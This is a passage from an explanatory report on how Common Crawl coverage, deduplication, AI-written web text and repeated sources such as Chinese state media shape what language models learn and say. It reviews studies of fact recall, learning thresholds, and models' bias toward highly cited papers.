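Paris and colleagues report a coverage (*c*) of 0.78 for Common Crawl, at which the core makes up 46% of the crawl. The core's advantage is modest and the same in every crawl. It grows if a developer pools many crawls and keeps the repeats, because the same core page can then enter the corpus many times. According to Baack, about half of the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one.

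It is still unclear how well the ranking reflects a site's importance. In the thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, started by Behrendt (2022), Nagel reported comparing it with other public rankings and being unable to say which was better. The other rankings cover only the top million sites, while Common Crawl was fetching pages from more than 30 million domains.

### How concentrated the sources are

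No single website dominates a recent crawl. In December 2025, the ten largest domains together supplied about 1.6% of the pages.

| Domain | Share of pages, December 2025 | Separate hosts |
|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | 0.89% | 243,824 |
| wikipedia.org | 0.20% | 368 |
| wordpress.org | 0.086% | 215 |
| google.com | 0.073% | 198 |
| fandom.com | 0.067% | 8,944 |
| youtube.com | 0.013% | 11 |
| github.com | 0.011% | 42 |

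The largest entry, blogspot.com, is a collection of nearly a quarter of a million blogs, not a single source. In a sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, *Organize the Web* (2025) counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

Page counts can misrepresent a source's share of training data, however, because models train on tokens. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, eight hosts supplied 4.5% of the web documents but 33.4% of the tokens in them. One host contributed 9.3% of the tokens from 0.09% of the documents. Among the corpus's PDF files, the top eight hosts supplied about 12% of both documents and tokens. A few sites with very long pages can therefore dominate a specialised corpus that looks diverse by document count.

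Concentration is much stronger in small languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. Models may therefore learn these languages largely from scripture. Missionaries and translators have put the Bible online in many languages in which hardly anyone else publishes, which explains this concentration better than cumulative advantage does.

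Developers can change these shares after the crawl by applying quality filters. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that one popular filter favours sites such as britannica.com, while another favours reddit.com and stackexchange.com. Developers may also have a practical reason to keep obscure sites. Badoni and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections of the same web data. Text from central hosts helped with symbolic reasoning, and text from peripheral hosts helped with science and factual knowledge. An equal mix averaged 41.4% across 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for a random selection. The models were small and the gain was modest, but the result does not support building a corpus only from the best-connected sites.

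Domain counts also miss the dominance of a source whose text is republished on many sites, which matters more for viewpoints. If 300 newspapers print the same agency report, or the same article placed by a government, it appears under 300 domains. Deduplication determines how many of those copies the model trains on.

### What deduplication removes

Developers usually remove exact copies first. Software computes a hash of each document, a short code derived from its text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so the software keeps one document per hash. For *Olmo 3*, this step removed 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion, and further deduplication reduced them to 9.7 billion. For the model in *K2-V2* (2025), the same step removed about 17% and left 40.2 billion. These rates probably reflect how many overlapping crawls a developer has pooled more than how repetitive the web is.

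A copy with one changed comma has a different hash, so finding near-duplicates requires a second method, usually MinHash. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, reports its MinHash settings in full.

1. Software cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number that occur in either.
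2. It applies a random hash function to every run in a document and keeps only the smallest result. For two documents, this smallest value matches with probability *s*. Repeating the step with 64 functions gives each document a signature of 64 numbers.
3. It divides the signature into eight bands of eight numbers. Two documents become candidates if they agree on a whole band.
4. It groups the duplicates it finds into clusters and keeps one document from each. *Wieszcz-XIX* keeps the longest.

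The bands avoid the need to compare every document with every other. All eight numbers in a band match with probability $s^8$, so a pair becomes a candidate with probability

$$1-(1-s^8)^8$$

This gives 99% for a similarity of 0.9 and 77% for 0.8, but only 3% for 0.5. Some developers add a final check. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares candidates by edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It skips this check for some long or highly repetitive documents, and its developers accept that they will delete some pages that are not duplicates.

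Small changes to a copied article are enough to prevent MinHash from detecting it. Each changed word affects up to five runs, so similarity falls much faster than the share of changed words rises. The following figures assume a 500-word article with evenly spread changes.

| Words changed | Similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.66 | 27% |
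| 30 | 0.54 | 5% |

An editor who changes 30 words has altered 6% of the article and kept all of its content. Syndicated news can escape detection even when no one edits it. If two newspapers print the same 400-word report and each page has another 200 words of different text, the similarity is about 0.5, and the chance of detection is 3%. Deduplication also missed repeated text in *Wieszcz-XIX*. It removed only 0.2% of the corpus, and when the developers then drew 2,944 documents for testing, about 6% of them had at least half their text in the remaining training data.

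Deduplication limits verbatim copying but removes almost no repetition in other forms. If 500 websites post an identical press release, the corpus keeps one copy, but it keeps all 500 texts if 500 people make the same argument in their own words. This is often reasonable for human writing, since 500 separate authors are better evidence of a widely held view than one text copied 500 times. But a language model can now produce 500 different wordings of one argument in minutes, and MinHash keeps them just as it would keep texts by 500 people.

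Developers partly choose the cap, even for exact copies. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, tested how far deduplication should go while building FineWeb, an English web corpus. It first removed near-duplicates across all its Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. A model trained on the result did hardly better than one trained without this step. In a snapshot from 2013, the process removed more than 90% of the text, and a model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the remaining text, which had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so the process had removed much of the best material.

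Hugging Face then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which worked better. But this means a page that stays online through 20 snapshots can enter the corpus 20 times, so the permanent core of domains keeps some of the advantage that full deduplication would have removed. This favors pages that stay online and that the crawler keeps revisiting, whatever their viewpoint.

Other developers remove duplicates and later put some repetition back. *FineWeb2* keeps one copy from each cluster of duplicates and then repeats documents according to how many copies it found. *K2-V2* describes control over repetition as the main benefit of removing near-duplicates, because developers can then choose which documents a model trains on more than once. A source's weight in training can therefore be much higher or lower than its weight on the web, and a count of pages in the crawl cannot show which.

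### How much of the web models now write

The largest recent measurement is the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). It sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in total. It scored each page with Open Pangram, a detector whose scale runs from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Pages scoring at least 0.2 counted as showing signs of AI writing or editing, so the category includes text that people wrote and a model revised.

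In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages met that standard. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The overall figure is lower because a crawl contains many old pages. If the detector flags 35% of newer pages and 1% of older ones, the total reaches 10% when newer pages make up about a quarter of the sample.

That 1% is roughly the share the detector flagged in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it is a useful guide to the detector's false positive rate. If the detector still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses no AI text, the true share of AI-written pages in July 2026 was about 9%.

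The 35% figure is less certain. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. That leaves at most about 1,500 dated pages in the July sample, enough to keep random error to a few percentage points. The bigger problem is that dated pages are not typical. Blogs and news sites often date their pages, while shops and company sites may not, and AI use could differ between these types of site.

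Pew also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Most pages are clearly human-written and easy to agree on, which raises that figure. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 out of 1. The same company makes both detectors, so they may share some errors. Counts of punctuation and phrases give some independent support. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. People may have picked up some of these habits, but detector errors cannot explain the increases.

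AI writing is spread very unevenly across the web.

| Pages with signs of AI writing | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2026, to July | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The .gov figure for 2026 is about five pages out of 669, and neither the .gov nor the .edu figure is clearly above the detector's false-positive rate. A new crawl therefore probably still contains mostly human writing on subjects that universities and government agencies cover, but models may have written a much larger share of the text on subjects such as which mattress to buy.

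Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured new material more directly in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled websites from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages, for each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025. For each address, they ran an AI-text detector on the longest paragraph of the oldest saved version, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT.

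Pew cites this result as broadly in line with its own 35%, but Dolezal and colleagues estimated the share among new sites in mid-2025, whereas Pew averaged over all pages dated from late 2022 to July 2026. If the share had risen steadily from zero to 35% by mid-2025 and then stopped, the average over Pew's period would be only about 23%, assuming equal numbers of pages from each month. So either the share kept rising after mid-2025, or Pew's dated pages contain more AI text or more recent material than this calculation assumes. Both studies also rely on the Pangram detector, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated detectors would be.

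Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text makes the web more uniform. They converted each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar pairs of pages were. Pages with AI text were 33% more similar to each other than pages without it. Months with more AI text also had higher average similarity (correlation 0.47) and more pages with a positive tone (correlation 0.56).

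The 33% difference is between an average similarity of 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the others, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. Two random AI pages are therefore still about very different things. The measure also mixes subject with opinion, so it doesn't show that AI pages take the same side on disputed questions. AI pages would also look more alike if people just used AI more for marketing than for diaries.

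The study found no significant link between AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because with 33 monthly observations only a correlation above roughly 0.34 counts as significant. The correlation for style was 0.24. The style test was also crude, since it compared which three-character sequences appeared in the first 2,000 characters of each page. The positive findings have a weakness too. AI text increased over the whole period, so it would correlate with anything else that changed steadily during those years.

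### From the crawl to the training mix

These figures don't measure the share of model-written text in a training corpus. Around 35% of new pages may contain AI writing, but only 10% of pages in the July 2026 crawl did, and a corpus built from many years of crawls would have a smaller share. If a developer pooled Pew's samples from 2021 to mid-2026, giving each half-year equal weight, about 3.5% of the .com pages would show signs of AI writing, and about one percentage point of that would be false positives. Filtering can then raise or lower the share, depending on whether AI pages pass the filters more or less often than human-written ones.

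The 10% figure will probably keep rising even if people's use of AI does not, because a crawl comes to resemble the recent web more closely as new pages accumulate and old ones disappear. But even at 35%, the majority in the earlier 70/30 example gained only about four points before its share settled. Under that example's assumptions, accidental AI text is still too scarce to make a lead grow much.

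Developers also add model-written text on purpose, and this can be a much larger share of the training data. A common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a crawled page, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The rewritten version goes into the corpus, often alongside the original. Rephrasing produces more usable text from a limited supply of good pages, and it can make a badly written page with useful content readable. Ordinary deduplication doesn't remove the rewritten version because its wording is new.

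The disclosed amounts of model-written text differ widely. Models generated 1.9 trillion (30%) of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, a corpus that Nvidia built from Common Crawl and released in late 2024. Microsoft reported that synthetic text made up 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, a small model also from late 2024, and that rewritten web pages made up another 15%.

*Olmo 3* describes the 5.9 trillion tokens of its main pretraining mix as natural data, such as web pages, academic PDFs and code. Two shorter stages followed. One used 100 billion tokens that combined the best pretraining data with exercises in mathematics, code and question answering, and the other used 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model on long documents. Even if models had written all the text in both later stages, it would make up less than 4% of the total. The natural data may also include web pages written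 with AI.

Rephrasing can directly increase a source's share of a corpus. Suppose a source supplies 1% of a corpus, and a developer adds four rewritten versions of each of its pages, each as long as the original, and changes nothing else. The source's content now makes up 4.8% of the corpus. Like a filter's preference, this advantage is constant unless the developer selects pages because they are already common.

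Rephrased text may in some respects be less of a risk than its volume suggests. When a model rewrites an existing page, the position comes mostly from that page, whereas sharpening can affect which side a model takes when it answers a disputed question from scratch. If the rewriting is faithful, pages split 70/30 between two positions produce rewrites split 70/30, however many the developer adds. A corpus with 30% rephrased text could then stay closer to the proportions in human-written text than one with 10% of text that models wrote from scratch.

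## Does repeating a claim or viewpoint change what a model says?

A source that fills more of the corpus has an advantage only if the extra text changes what the model writes. A model does recall a fact better when its corpus mentions that fact more often, although the gain from each further mention depends on how common the fact already is. There is less evidence about viewpoints, and the best of it comes from one project on state media.

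### How recall rises with repetition

It is well established that repetition in training data affects what a model says. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that a model's accuracy on a fact depends heavily on how often the fact occurs in its pretraining data. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answer questions more accurately when the corpus contains more relevant documents. Carlini and colleagues found that models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it was repeated in training, and that larger models memorise more. They estimated that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could reproduce about 1% of its training data.

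A model may give a common answer when the right one is rare. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes how GPT-3 often named a common entity such as "America" when the correct answer was obscure, such as the Namibian town of Keetmanshoop.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives some idea, from more recent measurements, of how fast recall improves. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of twenty computer science topics without using a search engine. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 described papers that do not exist. Niimi then compared the 81 references that had a matching real paper and a similarity score with the papers' citation counts, a rough guide to how often the web mentions them.

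Each tenfold increase in citations added about 0.2 to the similarity between the model's reference and the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Recall began to improve noticeably at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. It reproduced titles and first authors correctly at lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers.

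Accuracy rises much less than proportionally with citations. Each tenfold increase in citations brings a fixed gain in accuracy, but a paper with 20,000 citations has little advantage over one with 2,000 because the model is already accurate on both. The sample is small, however, and GPT-4.1 chose the papers, so it probably left out many on which it would have been less accurate. Citation counts also differ from counts of pages in the training data, which OpenAI does not publish.

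Recalling separate facts also differs from choosing between contradictory claims. A model can recall two papers equally well, but when two claims contradict each other, a higher probability for one leaves less for the other. A logarithmic curve for recall therefore does not show that a viewpoint found on 90% of the pages appears in less than 90% of the answers.

### Facts too rare to learn

When a claim is rare in the training data, repeating it more often can have a much more than proportional effect on what a model says. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, wrote biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text, trained models on the mixture and asked them to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace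 is". The sentences varied in wording, so the models had to learn the facts rather than one string of words.

Gu and colleagues trained models on biographies mixed with other text. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing from them when they made up 25% or less of the mixture. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% at 40%. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the smaller model recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

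Their explanation is that a model has limited room to store information, and training uses that room where it improves predictions most. Storing one more bit about a particular fact helps only when that fact comes up. Storing one more bit about general web text helps a little almost everywhere, but the benefit shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. A fact becomes worth storing when its frequency exceeds a threshold that depends on the model's size *M*:

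$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly prediction errors on web text fall as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated it at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In a separate experiment with biographies of different frequencies, they measured 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar relationship in published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was.

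Near the threshold, small differences in frequency have large effects. In one experiment, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues deleted 44% of them and kept the total amount of biographical text the same, the remaining ones came up more often, and accuracy across the original set rose to 40%. When they deleted only 38%, accuracy was nearly zero.

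If the same applies to opinions, a viewpoint expressed through a few standard arguments could be easier to learn than one whose supporters all cite different facts, even if both fill the same number of pages. A minority source just below the threshold could also lose far more than you would expect from its small share. But developers have tended to build larger models over time, which lowers the threshold. This disadvantage should therefore shrink with each generation of models, unless the minority's share of the corpus falls faster than the threshold.

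The experiments used small models and facts that did not contradict each other. Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt changes with real data, where some facts are easier to learn than others.

### When sources contradict each other

An experiment on rival claims needs a corpus that contains two versions of the same fact. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives each mathematical problem one correct and one incorrect solution, in the same format. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct solution half the time. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better, but one with 86 million preferred the correct solution 59% of the time when the errors were random.

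Correct solutions all follow the same rules, while random errors have no pattern that a model could use to predict the next one. The advantage therefore depends on the content, not on the number of copies. It may not help against errors that are consistent with each other, such as a false theory that many pages explain in the same way. The advantage is a constant *c* in the earlier equation for the odds, and a true claim could have it whether it is the minority or the majority claim.

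A model can also favor a claim because of its style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,000 invented people two conflicting biographies in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. Each biography appeared in five wordings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on both biographies and tested to which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

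| Styles compared | Facts for which the model preferred the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply matching their style.

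Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour styles whose content usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added neutral biographies and varied how many agreed with the first group. Other people had only one biography from each group. When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model preferred each group's version about half the time. When they mostly supported the first group, the model also preferred that group's version for people who had no neutral biographies.

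The same thing happened when the sources differed only in whether an invented volume number was above or below 1,000. The effect also appeared with styles the model had already learned. When nine out of ten neutral biographies agreed with the novels, the model came to prefer novels to newspapers.

This comes closer to cumulative advantage than anything in the recall experiments. A source that agrees with the majority on old questions gets extra weight on a new question, where no majority supports it. If the outlets of a dominant political camp mostly agree with each other, a model might learn to favor their claims on subjects that few people have written about. Merton's famous scientists benefited similarly when they shared a discovery with an unknown colleague. But Li and colleagues showed the effect only by fine-tuning on artificial biographies. They did not test whether it arises in pretraining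 on real text, where agreement between sources is much harder to control.

Neither experiment measures whether a claim's share of the answers is larger than its share of the corpus. In the mathematical corpus, the two solutions were always equally common. Li and colleagues varied the support for each source but measured the result on biographies of other people. A direct test would train models from scratch on corpora in which one version of the same facts gets 50%, 70% or 90% of the mentions. Since pretraining rewards a model for matching proportions, the exponent $\gamma$ should be close to 1 for facts that are common enough to learn. Post-training can then narrow the answers.

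### From facts to viewpoints

Viewpoints are harder to count than facts, because people express them in many ways and often only imply them. Older models generalised poorly from their training text. According to *Language Model Behavior*, seeing the sentence "A robin is a bird" in pretraining did not make a model more likely to predict that robins can fly. If viewpoints worked like this, repeating a slogan would teach a model little beyond the slogan itself.

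Newer results suggest that training can have broader effects. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained on people's reactions to situations became more likely to choose replies that reflected the underlying belief. On test items at levels that the training had not covered, six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters shifted by 14 to 23 percentage points. Removing the test situations and replies that most resembled the training text left the shift about as large. Pages that never state a viewpoint may therefore still make a model favor it. However, this training was targeted, whereas a web corpus mixes reactions from people with opposing beliefs.

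### Chinese state media in a training corpus

The most thorough study of a repeated viewpoint in real training data is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They followed material from the Chinese government through a training corpus and into the answers of commercial models. They chose China because its government sends newspapers scripts to print, so the same wording can be traced across many outlets.

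Their first study compared two collections with CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. One collection had 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. Waight and colleagues call both collections state-coordinated media. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

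About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated wording. The share was higher among pages that named political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. State-coordinated wording is therefore rare in the corpus as a whole but more common on the subjects the government cares about most, and those pages matter most when someone asks a model about Chinese politics.

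Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every official Chinese website would still keep most of the matching text. Deduplication had not removed it either, because most matching pages shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article.

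Waight and colleagues counted 41 times as many pages containing state-coordinated text as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares pages containing copied text with pages hosted on a single site. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was about 12. The two source collections were similar in size, so the state-coordinated text had still spread much further.

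### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so in the second study, Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They selected a set of 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it completed the rest almost exactly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as large a share as of the other phrases.

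The state-coordinated phrases were no easier to guess, since their openings had more possible continuations in a sample of CulturaX than those of the general phrases. The state-coordinated phrases were also much rarer, with a median of 89 occurrences compared with 3,469. If memorisation depended only on the number of copies in CulturaX, the models should have memorised the general phrases far better. Many of the general phrases were website disclaimers, such as a statement that an article represents only its writer's views. Developers probably filter out much of this boilerplate, which would explain why models memorise it less well than its frequency on the web suggests. If so, a phrase's frequency in an open corpus is an unreliable guide to how often it appeared in a commercial model's training data.

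The completion rates also don't measure the proportion of state media that a model has memorised. Waight and colleagues chose common, distinctive phrases because a model is unlikely to reproduce a random sentence, even from a document it was trained on.

### Extra training on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

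- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random web pages from CulturaX without state-coordinated text, matched by length

They then gave each version the same training in following instructions, asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. After 6,400 scripted articles, the answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

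One of the questions was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 web pages. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country."

The effect was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. English answers changed less. Training on scripted news had a similar effect on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. That effect was weaker when the final training step used instructions in Chinese instead of English, which suggests that later training can partly offset what a model picks up from scripted news.

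The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so small changes in most answers could produce it. It also can't show whether the effect grows in proportion to the number of articles, because ten times as many articles could add at most another 20 percentage points.

The 6,400 articles, at up to 512 tokens each, contained at most about 3.3 million tokens, compared with 2 trillion in Llama 2's original training. But the articles came last in training, and recent training text tends to influence a model more than text from much earlier. The same articles scattered through a full pretraining run would probably have had a smaller effect. Waight and colleagues make this point and present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as an imitation of how companies train models.

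### The same question in two languages

If models draw mainly on Chinese text when they answer in Chinese, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this on commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to Chinese and English prompts, all translated into one language to hide which prompt each answered. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

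Waight and colleagues used language models to judge the answers to a longer list of questions. Claude Opus compared the answers of the two Claude models, and GPT-4o compared those of the two GPT models, so each also judged its own answers. The figures for China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Some of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

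The fifth study repeated the comparison with real users' questions from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The results were similar, so the earlier pattern did not depend on the researchers' choice of questions.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so its media are likely to supply much of the training text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest media, the two answers differed little, or the local-language answer was slightly more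 critical. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it is less likely to arise simply because some languages sound more positive.

This is still a correlation, and it could have other causes. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, in how much text they publish online and in what people dare to write, and any of these could affect a model's answers. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six. They also note that their two collections cover only part of the state's influence on Chinese text, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media.

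### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated several on models that were current when the paper came out. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern across countries for GPT-5.5. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the newer models. All of these models were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was very favourable in both languages.

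Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state-coordinated phrases, but part of that increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the output, so a longer output has more chances to contain one. Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem, and they still show that models complete state-coordinated phrases at least as often as general web text.

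The team also changed the comparison between countries, which now leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, this removed 2.5% of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The refused questions are probably among the most sensitive, so the figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are based on a milder set of questions than those for GPT-5.5.

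### Repetition, content and missing critics

These studies show that a government can influence the answers of models it does not control, but they do not isolate repetition as the cause. In the experiment with Llama 2, all three sets had the same number of documents, so the differences in their effects came from content. Scripted articles had more effect than other state-controlled articles on similar topics, probably because they praise the government more consistently. To measure repetition alone, researchers would have to vary only the number of copies of the same articles, or compare 10,000 copies of one article with 10,000 different articles that make the same argument.

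Language also matters, because a state that publishes in a language spoken mostly within its borders competes with fewer other writers than one that publishes in English. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it writes a lot about a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. In a smaller study of national vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health institutions affect models in the same way. The expected effect of consistent phrasing fits the results on rare facts, since a few standard sentences are more likely to cross the threshold than the same amount of varied text.

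Censorship can have the same effect as repetition with far less work. Suppose that 70 pages on some subject support the government and 30 criticise it. If censors delete 20 of the critical pages, support rises from 70% to 87.5%. To reach the same share by publishing more, the government would have to add 140 pages. A commercial model's Chinese answers reflect both the text the state spread and the text it removed, and the comparisons between languages cannot separate the two effects.

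### Why this is not yet a loop

All six studies follow text only from people to models. State-coordinated wording is common in the corpus because officials wrote it and told newspapers to print it, not because its existing share helped it grow. A government could spread a new slogan across the web as easily as an established one. The wording's advantage is therefore imposed from outside, like the advantage the filter gives one style of writing whether or not that style is in the majority.

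The studies also do not show that models exaggerate the viewpoint. Waight and colleagues measured how many pages contain state-coordinated wording and how often an answer in Chinese is more favourable than one in English. These are different quantities, and neither is the viewpoint's share of the corpus or of the answers. A model that exactly reproduced the balance of opinion in Chinese and English text could still give more favourable answers in Chinese.

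Messing reports that newer models tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese. A feedback loop would produce this trend, but so could increases in model size or developers' changes to the training data. Size is a plausible cause because the effect was stronger in Claude Opus than in Claude Sonnet, a smaller model released at the same time.

Waight and colleagues found that 46 of 98 sampled ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics were requests to write something new, often a school essay or a text for work. Some of these texts may end up online, where later models could train on them. To find out whether this strengthens the government's position in later models, researchers would have to check whether model-written pages about Chinese politics are more favourable to the government than pages people write on the same subjects. They would then have to train one model with the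 model-written pages and one without them, and compare the answers.

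## Do models favour leading sources and answers more than their data does?

The studies of state media did not settle whether models increase a leading source's share or only reproduce it. For most opinions, nobody can measure the opinion's share of both the training data and the model's answers. Scientific citation is an exception, because databases record how often each paper is cited. Researchers can therefore compare the references a model suggests with the ones human authors chose for the same text.

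### References from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, took 166 machine-learning papers that first appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended. They gave GPT-4 the opening of each paper without its reference list and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation without using a search engine. Over five runs, 64% of the suggestions were real papers. These real papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the papers the human authors had cited. The gap remained after controls for year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

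The same group ran a larger study across many fields, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper originally had, 274,951 in total. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real paper. Of these, roughly 90% were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and more than 60% were among the top 1%, over twice the rate in the human reference lists.

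The human reference lists are needed as a baseline because they also favour well-known papers. If a model drew its references at random from human lists, it would cite a paper with 1,000 citations ten times as often as one with 100. This would be proportional copying, with an exponent of 1, and the typical reference would still have far more citations than the typical paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers suggested by ten newer models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, while the median paper in the same fields had 50 to 100. Some of that gap would appear even if the models copied human habits exactly.

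Comparing models' recommendations with a list of very highly cited papers can hide a preference for leading sources. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models for 50 important papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. On average, the recommended papers had fewer citations than those on the researchers' comparison list. But the researchers had used citation counts to compile that list, so almost any other selection would also have had fewer citations.

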